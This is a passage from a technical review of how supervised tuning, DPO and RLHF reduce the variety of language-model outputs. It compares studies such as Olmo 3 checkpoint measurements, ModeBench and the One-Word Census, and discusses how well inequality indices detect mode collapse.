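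A more realistic experiment by the same team showed much less collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model and counted how many of ten responses were meaningfully different. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after a similar algorithm, with standard errors of about 0.25, so the differences are too small to show a loss of variety by that measure. A measure based on sentence embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while the variety of word sequences rose. Training made only three passes over the prompts, so the policy may still have been far from the optimum that the formulas above describe. Finding out how close a model has come to that optimum requires measurements on its checkpoints.

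## How much variety is lost in tuning, and at which stage?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further with RLHF, using a reward model based on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. They measured how much variety the RLHF step removed.

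They measured variety within a prompt and across prompts separately. For the first, they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, scored how much the summaries of each post differed, and averaged the scores. For the second, they took one summary of each post and scored the whole set together. They used three scores: the number of distinct word sequences, the distance between sentence embeddings, and a classifier's labels for whether sentences from different summaries imply or contradict one another.

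By the first two scores, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the supervised model's within a prompt. They were also less varied across prompts, but the gap was far smaller. The third score showed no meaningful difference in either case. Losing much more variety within prompts than across them means that the summary became easier to predict from the post. The RLHF model was closer to a policy that gives each prompt its own fixed answer than to one that uses a single template for every prompt. But summaries of different posts have to differ somewhat, so a shared template could be hard to detect in this task.

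Kirk and colleagues treat the small gap across prompts as evidence of the collapse that Janus had described. To check whether the reward model alone could explain it, they drew 16 summaries from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward. On the first two scores, these summaries were about as varied across prompts as the supervised model's, or more varied. The extra loss must therefore come from the reinforcement learning and not just from which summaries the reward model scores highly.

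They also tried stronger KL penalties, which should keep the tuned policy closer to the supervised one, but variety among responses to the same prompt fell further. With a very strong penalty, the optimal policy is almost the same as the supervised one, so these policies were probably some way from the optimum.

The experiment has two important limits. It starts from the supervised model, so it cannot show what variety supervised tuning had already removed. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful differences in variety in initial tests on models that follow general instructions. They suspect that their scores, which suit short texts, work badly on long answers.

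### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

Measuring all the variety lost in tuning requires the base model and a checkpoint from every later stage. Karouzos and colleagues used the ones released with Olmo 3. They compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured variety mainly by the average distance between the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt.

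The checkpoints belong to three lineages. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the supervised Think checkpoint and trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lineages then went through DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models skipped supervised tuning and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks:

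| Lineage | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct ended up with similar amounts of variety, but nearly all of Think's loss came in supervised tuning, while a good part of Instruct's came in DPO. Instruct's second round of supervised tuning started from a checkpoint that had already lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety. That round raised variety from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level, which gives the figure of −38.

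Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since two teacher models provide a narrower range of answers than many sources do. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that retraining any collapsed model may produce a similar recovery. Training both supervised models from the same base would be a cleaner test.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Instruct lineage lost 39 per cent of the base variety in supervised tuning, regained 21 points in DPO and lost 37 points in reinforcement learning. On CRUXEval, which tests predicting the output of code, the lineage lost 9 per cent in supervised tuning and 63 points in DPO. Depending on the benchmark, any of the three stages could therefore appear to be the main cause of the loss.

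In effective numbers, the average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final models:

| Task | Base | Think, final | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Value-laden questions (PRISM) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

These numbers depend heavily on the formula. The average distance between responses was 0.32 for the base model and 0.12 for Think. The Leinster–Cobbold diversity of order 2 is 1 divided by the average similarity, so these distances give effective numbers of about 1.5 and 1.1. The numbers also depend on the encoder, which may place two quite different methods close together because solutions to one mathematics problem share most of their content. It is therefore risky to conclude, as Karouzos and colleagues do, that 16 final answers on mathematics carry essentially no more semantic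 variety than one.

On many tasks, variety in wording and variety in meaning changed in opposite directions. For stories, the distance in meaning between Think's responses fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a score based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Measuring wording alone would therefore have shown a large gain in variety.

The RL-Zero models retained 93 per cent of the variety, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves it, because these models had not changed much. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. One RL-Zero model did improve on HumanEval, a coding test, from a success rate of 1.6 per cent to 66.5 per cent. The average distance between its correct solutions, measured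 with an encoder designed for code, was 0.124, compared with 0.168 for the base model. The base model's figure is a weak benchmark because it solved few of these problems.

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might itself narrow the answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip it. The distance between answers roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks, for example from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts, contrary to their conclusion that variety did not recover on any task. The summaries also became worse, winning 12.5 per cent of comparisons with reference summaries instead of 38.2 per cent, so part of the added variety was probably error.

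### Fewer errors or fewer correct answers?

A tuned model can lose variety by giving fewer wrong answers, which is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct responses only, for six tasks with answers that a program can check. On GSM8K, the average distance between all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, a drop of 0.121. The distance between correct responses fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70 per cent of the loss on this task remains when errors are left out.

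Karouzos and colleagues report shares somewhat different from those in this calculation. They attribute 57 to 64 per cent of the loss on mathematics to narrowing among correct answers, 83 per cent on a test of following formatting instructions, 38 per cent on a set of simple Python problems called MBPP, and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval. However, the averages in their appendix give about 65 per cent for MBPP. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but both calculations put the formatting test highest and HumanEval lowest.

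Narrowing among correct answers makes repeated attempts less useful, because the attempts resemble one another. Voting, a common technique, samples many answers and takes the most frequent one. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49 per cent of the time on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as far apart, and it gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

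Embeddings distinguish solutions only roughly, and ModeBench, which d'Aliberti and colleagues released in October 2026, does not use them. Each of its problems has several correct solutions, and a program checks both whether a response is right and which solution it gives. The five domains are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, algebra, Python code and planning under constraints. Every valid graph colouring counts as a separate solution, and so do algebra responses that reach the same answer by different steps.

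The number of different correct solutions in a sample depends on the policy's accuracy as well as its variety. Suppose a policy is right 20 per cent of the time and divides its correct responses equally among four solutions. Eight responses then contain 1.35 different correct solutions on average. If training raises accuracy to 95 per cent but leaves only two solutions, again equally common, the average rises by almost half, to 1.99, even though the policy has lost two of its four solutions.

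ModeBench instead uses the chance that two correct responses give different solutions:

1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct responses. This is 1 minus the Simpson concentration, estimated from pairs of different responses. The effective number of solutions at order 2 is therefore 1/(1 − score):

| Case | Score | Effective number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Two solutions used equally | 0.500 | 2.0 |
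| Most varied model with under 2 billion parameters | 0.570 | 2.3 |
| Average of seven frontier models | 0.232 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, graph colouring at level 3 | 0.049 | 1.05 |

When problems differ in how varied their solutions are, converting the average score to an effective number understates the average effective number. If a policy always gives the same solution to half the problems and uses four solutions equally often on the rest, the average effective number is 2.5, but the average score of 0.375 converts to 1.6.

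d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of the five domains with three reinforcement learning algorithms and repeated every run with five random seeds. The score fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of domain and algorithm. The decline was steepest for Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with one of the algorithms it did so for as few as 22.

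They also tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All seven produced fewer than 1.5 effective solutions, on problems with up to 355 known ones. More sampling hardly helped. In 512 attempts at each Python problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found on average between one and four of the several hundred solutions. Mixing the responses of two models covered more solutions than either model alone, because different models produce different ones.

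The frontier results show how concentrated these models are, but not how they became that way, because nobody outside the companies can test the checkpoints from before tuning. The training experiments do show variety falling, but they used verifiable rewards, which treat all correct solutions alike, instead of human preferences. A reward learned from human raters could also favor particular solutions, adding to whatever narrowing the training process causes by itself.

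Accuracy could improve without the narrowing. d'Aliberti and colleagues also tried storing one verified example of each solution the model finds and continuing to train on all of them equally. Adding this method to the same algorithms raised both accuracy and the variety of correct solutions at three model sizes.

Even so, a tuned model can produce more usable variety than a base model. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, supervised and preference-tuned models from the Llama family. They removed the goals from 108 programming problems, leaving only a description of the input, so that a model could write any program that accepted it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs.

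Measures that ignored validity often showed less variety after preference tuning. When only valid programs counted, the preference-tuned models scored higher than the base and supervised models because far more of their programs were valid. Their valid programs were less varied, however, than those of the other models.

Shypula and colleagues define two measures. The first divides the number of different valid programs by the number sampled, so it rises with accuracy, as the count in the earlier example does. The second compares pairs of programs and, as printed, treats a working program and a broken one as different. A policy that writes the same working program half the time and fails otherwise would score 0.5 on this measure, the same as a policy that always succeeds and uses two programs equally often.

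They found a similar advantage for preference-tuned models on 100 story prompts. A model judge rated quality and similarity, and each pair's score was the product of its two quality ratings and its dissimilarity. Raising both ratings from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the score by 2.56, enough to offset a 60 per cent fall in dissimilarity. A similar trade-off appears in the Olmo 3 results, where the final models' stories beat the base model's in over 97 per cent of comparisons, while the distance between stories fell by 63 per cent.

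Such a score suits someone who wants as many good stories as possible from a fixed number of attempts. It is misleading for detecting mode collapse, because a gain in quality can hide the loss of acceptable styles.

### One-word answers from 105 models

People can disagree about whether two stories or two programs are the same. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided most of this ambiguity by asking 105 models for single words. Each model responded eight times to almost all of the 96 prompts, such as a request to name a tree. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants, then counted exact matches.

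In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of all responses:

| Category | Commonest answer | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 95% |
| Tool | hammer | 95% |
| Flower | rose | 92% |
| Any word at all | serendipity | 46% |
| Country | Japan, France and Canada were all common | 31% for the top answer |
| Virtue | honesty | 23% |

In the median category, the most common answer made up 58 per cent of answers. Answers from the 87 models from major laboratories were at least as concentrated as those from the whole group, so smaller models did not cause the concentration.

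These shares pool the responses of many models, so they measure agreement between models as well as repetition within each one. But pooling never makes shares less even, so the strongest results are also evidence of concentration within individual policies. If 95 per cent of the pooled answers are "oak", two answers from the same model must match with a probability of at least 0.90 on average.

To compare models with people, Parikh used an older American study in which people listed examples of various categories, and took each person's first answer. In the 20 categories shared by the two studies, the most common answer made up an average of 69 per cent of models' responses and 36 per cent of people's. Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20. For the 14 categories with complete human data, Parikh also counted each model only once, using its most frequent answer.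 The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

The figures compare a group of models with a group of people, so they do not show that a model repeats itself more than an individual would. One person asked eight times for a tree might well say "oak" every time. The human participants were American undergraduates around 2004, and they listed many examples instead of choosing one.

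When naming countries, the models gave more varied answers than people did. In the human study, 66 per cent of people named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 responses. People tend to name the country they live in, and a model has no home country. A model trained to imitate those people would have needed to concentrate its answers more, so models can be either more or less varied than people.

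Post-training does not always reduce variety. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but the earlier model gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and the later one in 7. The gap shrank when both models had to give their most probable answer, so most of it came from how widely v3.2 sampled.

In Parikh's test, 22 of the 25 models that let users turn reasoning off gave answers closer to the group's when it was on. Karouzos and colleagues found that reasoning had little effect on most of their tasks, but they measured how much one model's answers differ from each other rather than from other models' answers.

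### Supervised tuning or preference tuning?

Parikh also gave the prompts to checkpoints from three open training pipelines, drawing 20 answers per prompt at each stage. Raising 2 to the power of the reported entropies, which are in bits, gives these effective numbers of answers:

| Model | Base | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
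| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 15.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Supervised tuning caused the largest loss of variety in every case, and it moved the answers further towards those of the 105 models than any later stage did. A model's average surprise score against the group is roughly its own entropy plus the KL divergence of its answers from the group's. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the divergence fell from about 2.7 to 1.1 bits in supervised tuning and then stayed level, although its answers continued to narrow slightly.

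Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Parikh cites work by Liu that traces the loss of variety within a model to preference optimisation, the group of methods that includes DPO. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier studies that attributed narrower stories to DPO, narrower creative writing to the reward step, and narrower reasoning to supervised tuning.

Part of the dispute comes from how losses are measured. If each stage's loss is given as a percentage of the base model's variety, the first stage has the most to remove. In the Instruct lineage, supervised tuning removed 38 per cent of the base model's variety. DPO then reduced variety from 62 to 39 per cent of the base level, removing 37 per cent of what remained. Measured against what each stage started with, the two were about equally severe. In the Think lineage, DPO removed only about a tenth of what remained, so its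 effect depends on the model it starts from.

Some of the base model's apparent variety consists of failures to answer the question, so some of the variety lost in supervised tuning is the model learning to answer. To address this, Parikh measured the probabilities that each model gave to the group's most common answers, about six per category. Olmo 3.1 32B already ranked the group's favourite first in 68 per cent of categories before any tuning, and supervised tuning left that figure unchanged. The favourite's share of the probability among these common answers rose from 0.44 to 0.58, compared with a rise from 0.23 to 0.54 in its share of the sampled answers. By this fairer measure, supervised tuning still concentrated the model's probability, but by much less, and mostly on answers that the base model already preferred.

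The untuned Olmo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word. After supervised tuning, the word was its most common answer, at 14 per cent. DPO then reduced that share to 7 per cent, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2 per cent. So a later stage can weaken a preference that supervised tuning created, even while the model's answers become less varied overall.

The answer also depends on how variety is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguished variety in the model's next-token probabilities from variety in whole responses, and found that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. A policy's next-token probabilities could become more concentrated while its responses still express the same range of opinions, or its wording could vary while it repeats one opinion.

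*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* reports that variety did not necessarily collapse during alignment when only differences that mattered for the type of task were counted, such as methods in mathematics and viewpoints in advice. Earlier studies had found that token entropy falls. The paper used model judges to identify the relevant differences. On 105 pairs of responses, their decisions correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority of human annotators, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. In GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, the number of meaningfully different responses also hardly changed.

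The paper describes its alignment experiments as preliminary, so they are weaker evidence than the 15 tasks in the Olmo 3 study. They do raise the possibility that users would not care about some of the loss measured by embeddings. Running the same judges on the Olmo 3 checkpoints would test this directly.

Supervised tuning on narrow data can remove most of a model's variety before any reward is involved, and DPO can remove a large part of what is left. There is less evidence about rewards learned from people. The DPO data for Olmo 3 Instruct included pairs judged by a GPT model, and the reinforcement learning in ModeBench used programs as judges. Of these studies, only Kirk and colleagues' isolates the effect of reinforcement learning with a reward learned from human comparisons. It found a clear loss of variety in summaries but none in answers to general instructions.

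## Are the surviving styles the ones that reward favours?

Tuning might narrow a policy onto the styles that earn the most reward, or onto styles that were common in the fine-tuning data. Variety would fall in either case, so telling the two apart requires scoring the reward for each style, measuring its share of outputs before and after tuning, and checking whether the higher-scoring styles gained share.

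The exact solution of the RLHF objective predicts how closely the two should match. If all responses in a style earn the same reward, then

log(tuned share / reference share) = reward/β − log Z

where log Z is the same for every style. In the advice example, sympathy went from 0.30 to 0.80 and direct recommendations from 0.25 to 0.10. Their log ratios differ by 1.90, so with β at 0.1, reward accounts for the whole shift only if sympathy scores 0.19 points higher. If the reward model scores the two equally, or prefers recommendations, something else picked the winner.

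The comparison should use the ratio of a style's share after tuning to its share before, not the tuned share alone, because a style that was common before tuning usually stays common even if it has no effect on reward. The reward-ranked concentration index described earlier could summarise in one number how closely survival matches reward.

DPO needs a different check because its implied reward is computed from the log ratio, so the two would always match. The analyst has to count how often each style wins in the preference data.

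### Do raters prefer typical text?

One hypothesis about what raters favour is typicality bias, a preference for familiar and predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the usefulness of the response, ε(x) depends only on the prompt, and α is the extra weight that raters give to text that a base model finds probable.

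The estimates of α use 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a data set that rates each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and have the same correctness rating. The test was whether the response with the higher average log-probability per token was also rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from another base model, with standard errors of about 0.07. Being one standard deviation more typical raised a response's odds of getting the better rating by 42 to 47 per cent.

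In four other preference data sets, the base models gave the preferred response the higher probability about 54 to 62 per cent of the time. GPT-4 judged the responses in one of them, so the pattern is not confined to human raters.

Equally correct responses can still differ in quality, though. Clear and complete responses may also be easier for a base model to predict, so raters could be rewarding clarity rather than familiarity.

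Putting this reward into the exact solution gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

When responses are equally useful, tuning raises their reference probabilities to a power above 1, so the most common response gains the most. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. If each opening in the advice example were a single response, typicality alone would raise sympathy's share from 30 to 73 per cent.

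However, this formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, so their estimate can't be used in it directly. For a response of n tokens, the corrected power is 1 + α/(βn), which is only 1.03 for 200 tokens.

Typicality could still determine which style survives. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a one-standard-deviation lead in typicality adds about 0.35 points of reward, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the two styles' probabilities by about 33. But this favours the style with more predictable wording, which a base model may rarely use.

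Reward models can also favour particular formats. Zhang and colleagues mention length and style as known biases. As remedies, they point to correcting a trained reward model's scores for these features and recalibrating the scores against rankings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models' answers. Even a small bias could matter. If a reward model adds 0.2 points for a bulleted list and β is 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the ratio of lists to equally good paragraphs by 7.4.

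### Scores for equally good answers

Errors in reward have the most influence when several answers are equally good, because nothing else separates them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied such cases using Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations. For each of 50 queries, they collected 25 human ratings of each of 15 responses and 25 human judgements on each of 10 pairs of responses. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The scores followed the average human rating less closely when responses were similar in quality or when raters disagreed.

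Part of that drop comes from the narrower spread of ratings among similar answers. Suppose a reward model's score is the human rating plus a random error, and the errors have the same standard deviation as the ratings. The correlation between score and rating is then 0.71. Among responses whose ratings have half that standard deviation, the same errors reduce the correlation to 0.45. A lower correlation therefore doesn't show that reward models are worse at judging similar answers.

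The errors could still cause concentration, since tuning amplifies them as if they were real differences in quality. But Jiang and colleagues did not sort the rated responses into styles, so their results cannot show whether reward models prefer the answers that language models keep repeating.

They measured repetition on 100 of the queries, collecting 50 responses to each from every model. Across 25 models, one model's responses to the same query had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of model-query pairs. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page.

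Responses to unrelated queries had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same query with different ideas also had similarities above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. Two responses could therefore be counted as convergent even if one compared time to a river and the other compared it to a thief.

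Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, in a run with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times as many, so Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a smaller effect remains. Its size is uncertain, partly because the 61 per cent may not refer to pairs. The text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the figure as a share of pairs, but the chart appears to count queries by the average similarity of their responses.

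The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the responses seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. In the original responses, 90 per cent used a river and only 3 per cent used weaving. In 750 new responses from 15 other models, 80 per cent used a river. The responses were thus more concentrated than two equal clusters would imply. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the example overstates how repetitive models are in general.

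The river is also an old and popular metaphor among people, and models may have learned it from them. Neither study has a matching set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the convergence comes from pretraining data, from tuning or from text that other models generated.

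### Lighthouses, names and dashes

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced some surviving styles back to training data. They asked four models from different developers for a story, using five slightly different wordings, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88 per cent of them. A lighthouse appeared in 51 per cent and a character called Elias in 26 per cent. One of the models was an Olmo model, so they could search the public data behind Olmo 3:

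| Text | "Elias" per million words | "Lighthouse" per million words |
|---|---|---|
| Published novels | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in the tuning data | 52.7 | 10.1 |
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 3,005 |

Typicality bias does not easily explain these surviving styles, because people seldom write about lighthouse keepers called Elias. But word counts are an imperfect test, because a base model might still favour the name when a prompt asks for a story. Hamilton and Mimno did not sample a base model.

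The 11 words became more common in the later stages of the tuning data. At least one appeared in 3.0 per cent of the stories for supervised tuning, 8.0 per cent of those for DPO and 10.9 per cent of those for reinforcement learning. This increase does not show that preferences selected the words, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted response in each preference pair. If the words were just as common in the rejected stories, DPO would not directly favour them. Hamilton and Mimno also did not report reward scores for the reinforcement learning stories. More than two-thirds of all the stories containing these words came from supervised tuning, which uses no reward.

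Suppressing a model's favourite character names can lead it to overuse others. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. They measured concentration with the pair estimator of Simpson concentration, the chance that two characters share a name. It averaged 7.3 per cent without countermeasures. Banning the most overused names shifted concentration onto other names and more than halved the proportion of characters with names found in civil registers. A method that also tracked and penalised newly repeated names cut the average to 0.4 per cent.

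The same thing happens with numbers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 per cent of attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 per cent of attempts. A reward for answering 42 might explain the first result, but the second suggests that the policy concentrates on whichever option ranks next.

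*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, sorted stories by type of opening and by emotional arc, meaning how the mood changes over the story. Variety in both collapsed even under training designed to preserve diversity. The paper attributes this to implicit preferences that training exploited and amplified, which is the reward explanation, but calls the diagnosis preliminary. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports that post-training also reduces variation in theme, emotion and style.

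Punctuation and layout are weaker evidence that tuning always pushes towards the same style. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes and Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, in essays by 12 tuned models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, while two Llama models used none. Eight human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so the highest model rate is within the human range.

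Freeburg argues that raters like tidy, structured prose and that RLHF amplified the dash in some model families. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the only model compared before and after tuning, em dashes fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words to none, and the number of Markdown features fell from 28 to 5 across ten essays. The drop in dashes is weak evidence, because the base model had produced only four. Freeburg had no base models to test for the other families, and so inferred from differences between developers that tuning raised their use of dashes.

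### Narrowing without a reward

A chat template is the fixed wrapping that marks which text comes from the user and where the model should reply. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without their templates, leaving the weights unchanged. Responses were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories from one collection, for example, removing the template doubled the average distance between responses, from 0.19 to 0.38.

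Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the variety. Yun and colleagues suggest that models learn during tuning to associate the dialogue format with a narrow set of replies. This doesn't require a reward, since one of the five models, a Tülu 3 checkpoint, had supervised tuning but no preference tuning, and its template still reduced variety on eight of nine tasks.

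Templates also complicate the comparison between the base and tuned models. If an analyst samples the base model with a plain prompt and the tuned model with its template, the change in style shares reflects both the change in weights and the change in prompt. Sampling the tuned model with and without its template would separate the two effects, although the model may answer less well in a format it did not see in training.

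Supervised tuning can narrow a policy by itself. Jang and colleagues asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. They measured the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match the target. Averaged over five tasks, the distances were:

| Model family | Base | Tuned |
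|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised, with no RLHF, yet its distance from the targets rose more than Llama's. Preference tuning can still increase the distance. In the Olmo 2 models, it rose from 0.24 to 0.32 with supervised tuning, then to 0.41 with DPO and 0.44 with reinforcement learning. Extra training on code did not increase it. A Qwen2.5 model trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly without instructions, was slightly closer to the targets than the original base model.

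The examples used in supervised tuning may determine which styles survive. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that relying on two teacher models caused much of the early loss of diversity in the Think lineage of Olmo 3. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* argues more generally that supervised tuning pulls a model towards low-entropy fine-tuning data, and finds that the problem worsens with scale. Teacher models complicate the question, because most have had preference tuning themselves. A student that copies their answers could pick up a style the teacher was rewarded for, without being rewarded itself.

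Base models also favour some answers over others. All three base models in the table failed the two tasks with five unequally likely options. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, the untuned Olmo 3.1 32B already ranked the group's favourite first in most categories. A reward that gives all acceptable answers the same score does not remove such a lead, so the most common style after tuning may be one the base model already favoured, even though the reward never favoured it.

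### Has anyone measured reward and style share together?

None of these studies reports both how particular styles score under a reward learned from people and what share of responses each style makes up before and after tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured a preference but did not train a policy on it. Jiang and colleagues collected reward scores but did not sort the responses into styles. Hamilton and Mimno counted words in training data and stories but had no reward scores.

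Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing whether the reward favours the surviving styles. They selected the supervised model's summaries that the reward model scored highest, and this did not noticeably reduce variety across posts, which suggests that the reward model did not favour one template for every post. But they did not report this test for repeated summaries of the same post, where RLHF had removed the most variety.

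Changing the preferences and retraining would be a stronger test than comparing scores with shares. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) developed a DPO recipe that could be used for this in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*. They sample answers from a base model and its tuned version, have the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers, and filter the results for safety and quality. The resulting preference pairs are meant to bring back different valid answers. If the styles that win more of the new pairs also gain the most share, preferences can decide which styles survive. That would not prove that ordinary human ratings caused the original loss of diversity.

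Reward and style share are both known in some experiments where the experimenters set the reward. For example, in GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the answers 1 and 2, both answers earned the same reward, so reward cannot explain which answer survived in the runs that collapsed onto one.

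## How well would the indices detect collapse, and when would they mislead?

A limited search of preprints about the Gini coefficient found no study that checks an inequality index against known mode collapse in RLHF. Tests of the Theil or Atkinson index may exist outside that search.

The closest evidence comes from self-training, in which a model trains repeatedly on text it has generated. *Richness Is Not Evenness* reports nine rounds of self-training with GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model. In samples of 13,000 words, the final model used 24 per cent fewer different words than the original. But its most common words had become less dominant, and the Simpson concentration of its words had fallen by almost half. An analyst who tracked only that index would have reported that variety had increased. Over the same nine rounds, the model's perplexity on real text, which rises as its predictions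 get worse, had grown about fourfold.

The same paper tests an alarm that uses changes in vocabulary size and in the share of the most common word. The alarm went off in all 95 runs in which perplexity at least doubled. It also went off in all three runs in which the model trained on human text and got better at prediction, so it detected change of any kind, harmful or not.

*Learning by Surprise* (2024) also studies self-training and uses the Gini coefficient of next-token probabilities as one measure of collapse. Neither paper involves a reward, and both measure how probability is distributed across words or tokens, not styles.

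### Collapses that an index can miss

An index can fail to show a collapse if the analyst lists only the styles that appear in each sample. If tuning left only two of the five openings in the advice example, with equal shares, the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.20 to 0 when calculated over those two, but rise to 0.60 when calculated over all five.

The GPT-2 experiments covered 15 combinations of sampling settings, and the published averages are enough to work out the Theil index over the words in each text. The index fell in all 15, whether the number of different words dropped by 95 per cent or more than tripled. In one setting, the entropy of the words fell by 3.06 bits, a severe collapse, but the Theil index fell by 1.18 bits, which suggests that the words were used more evenly.

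Żatuchin describes a similar case in brand recommendations. Prompts framed around women drew recommendations for fewer brands but spread them slightly more evenly. The system would have looked approximately fair by the Gini coefficient alone.

The indices also fail to detect narrowing within a style. Suppose the replies that open with sympathy used to recommend ten actions equally often and now all recommend the same one. The shares of the five openings have not changed, so no index computed from them changes. If the analyst instead counts each combination of opening and action as a style, and the other openings always lead to one action each, the effective number of styles falls from 9.4 to 4.7.

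*Beneath the Diff* (2026) reports this kind of narrowing in AI agents that do research by editing code. The text of the agents' edits stayed varied, but when the researchers sorted the edits by purpose, such as adjusting the learning rate, they found that the agents were increasingly attempting the same kind of change.

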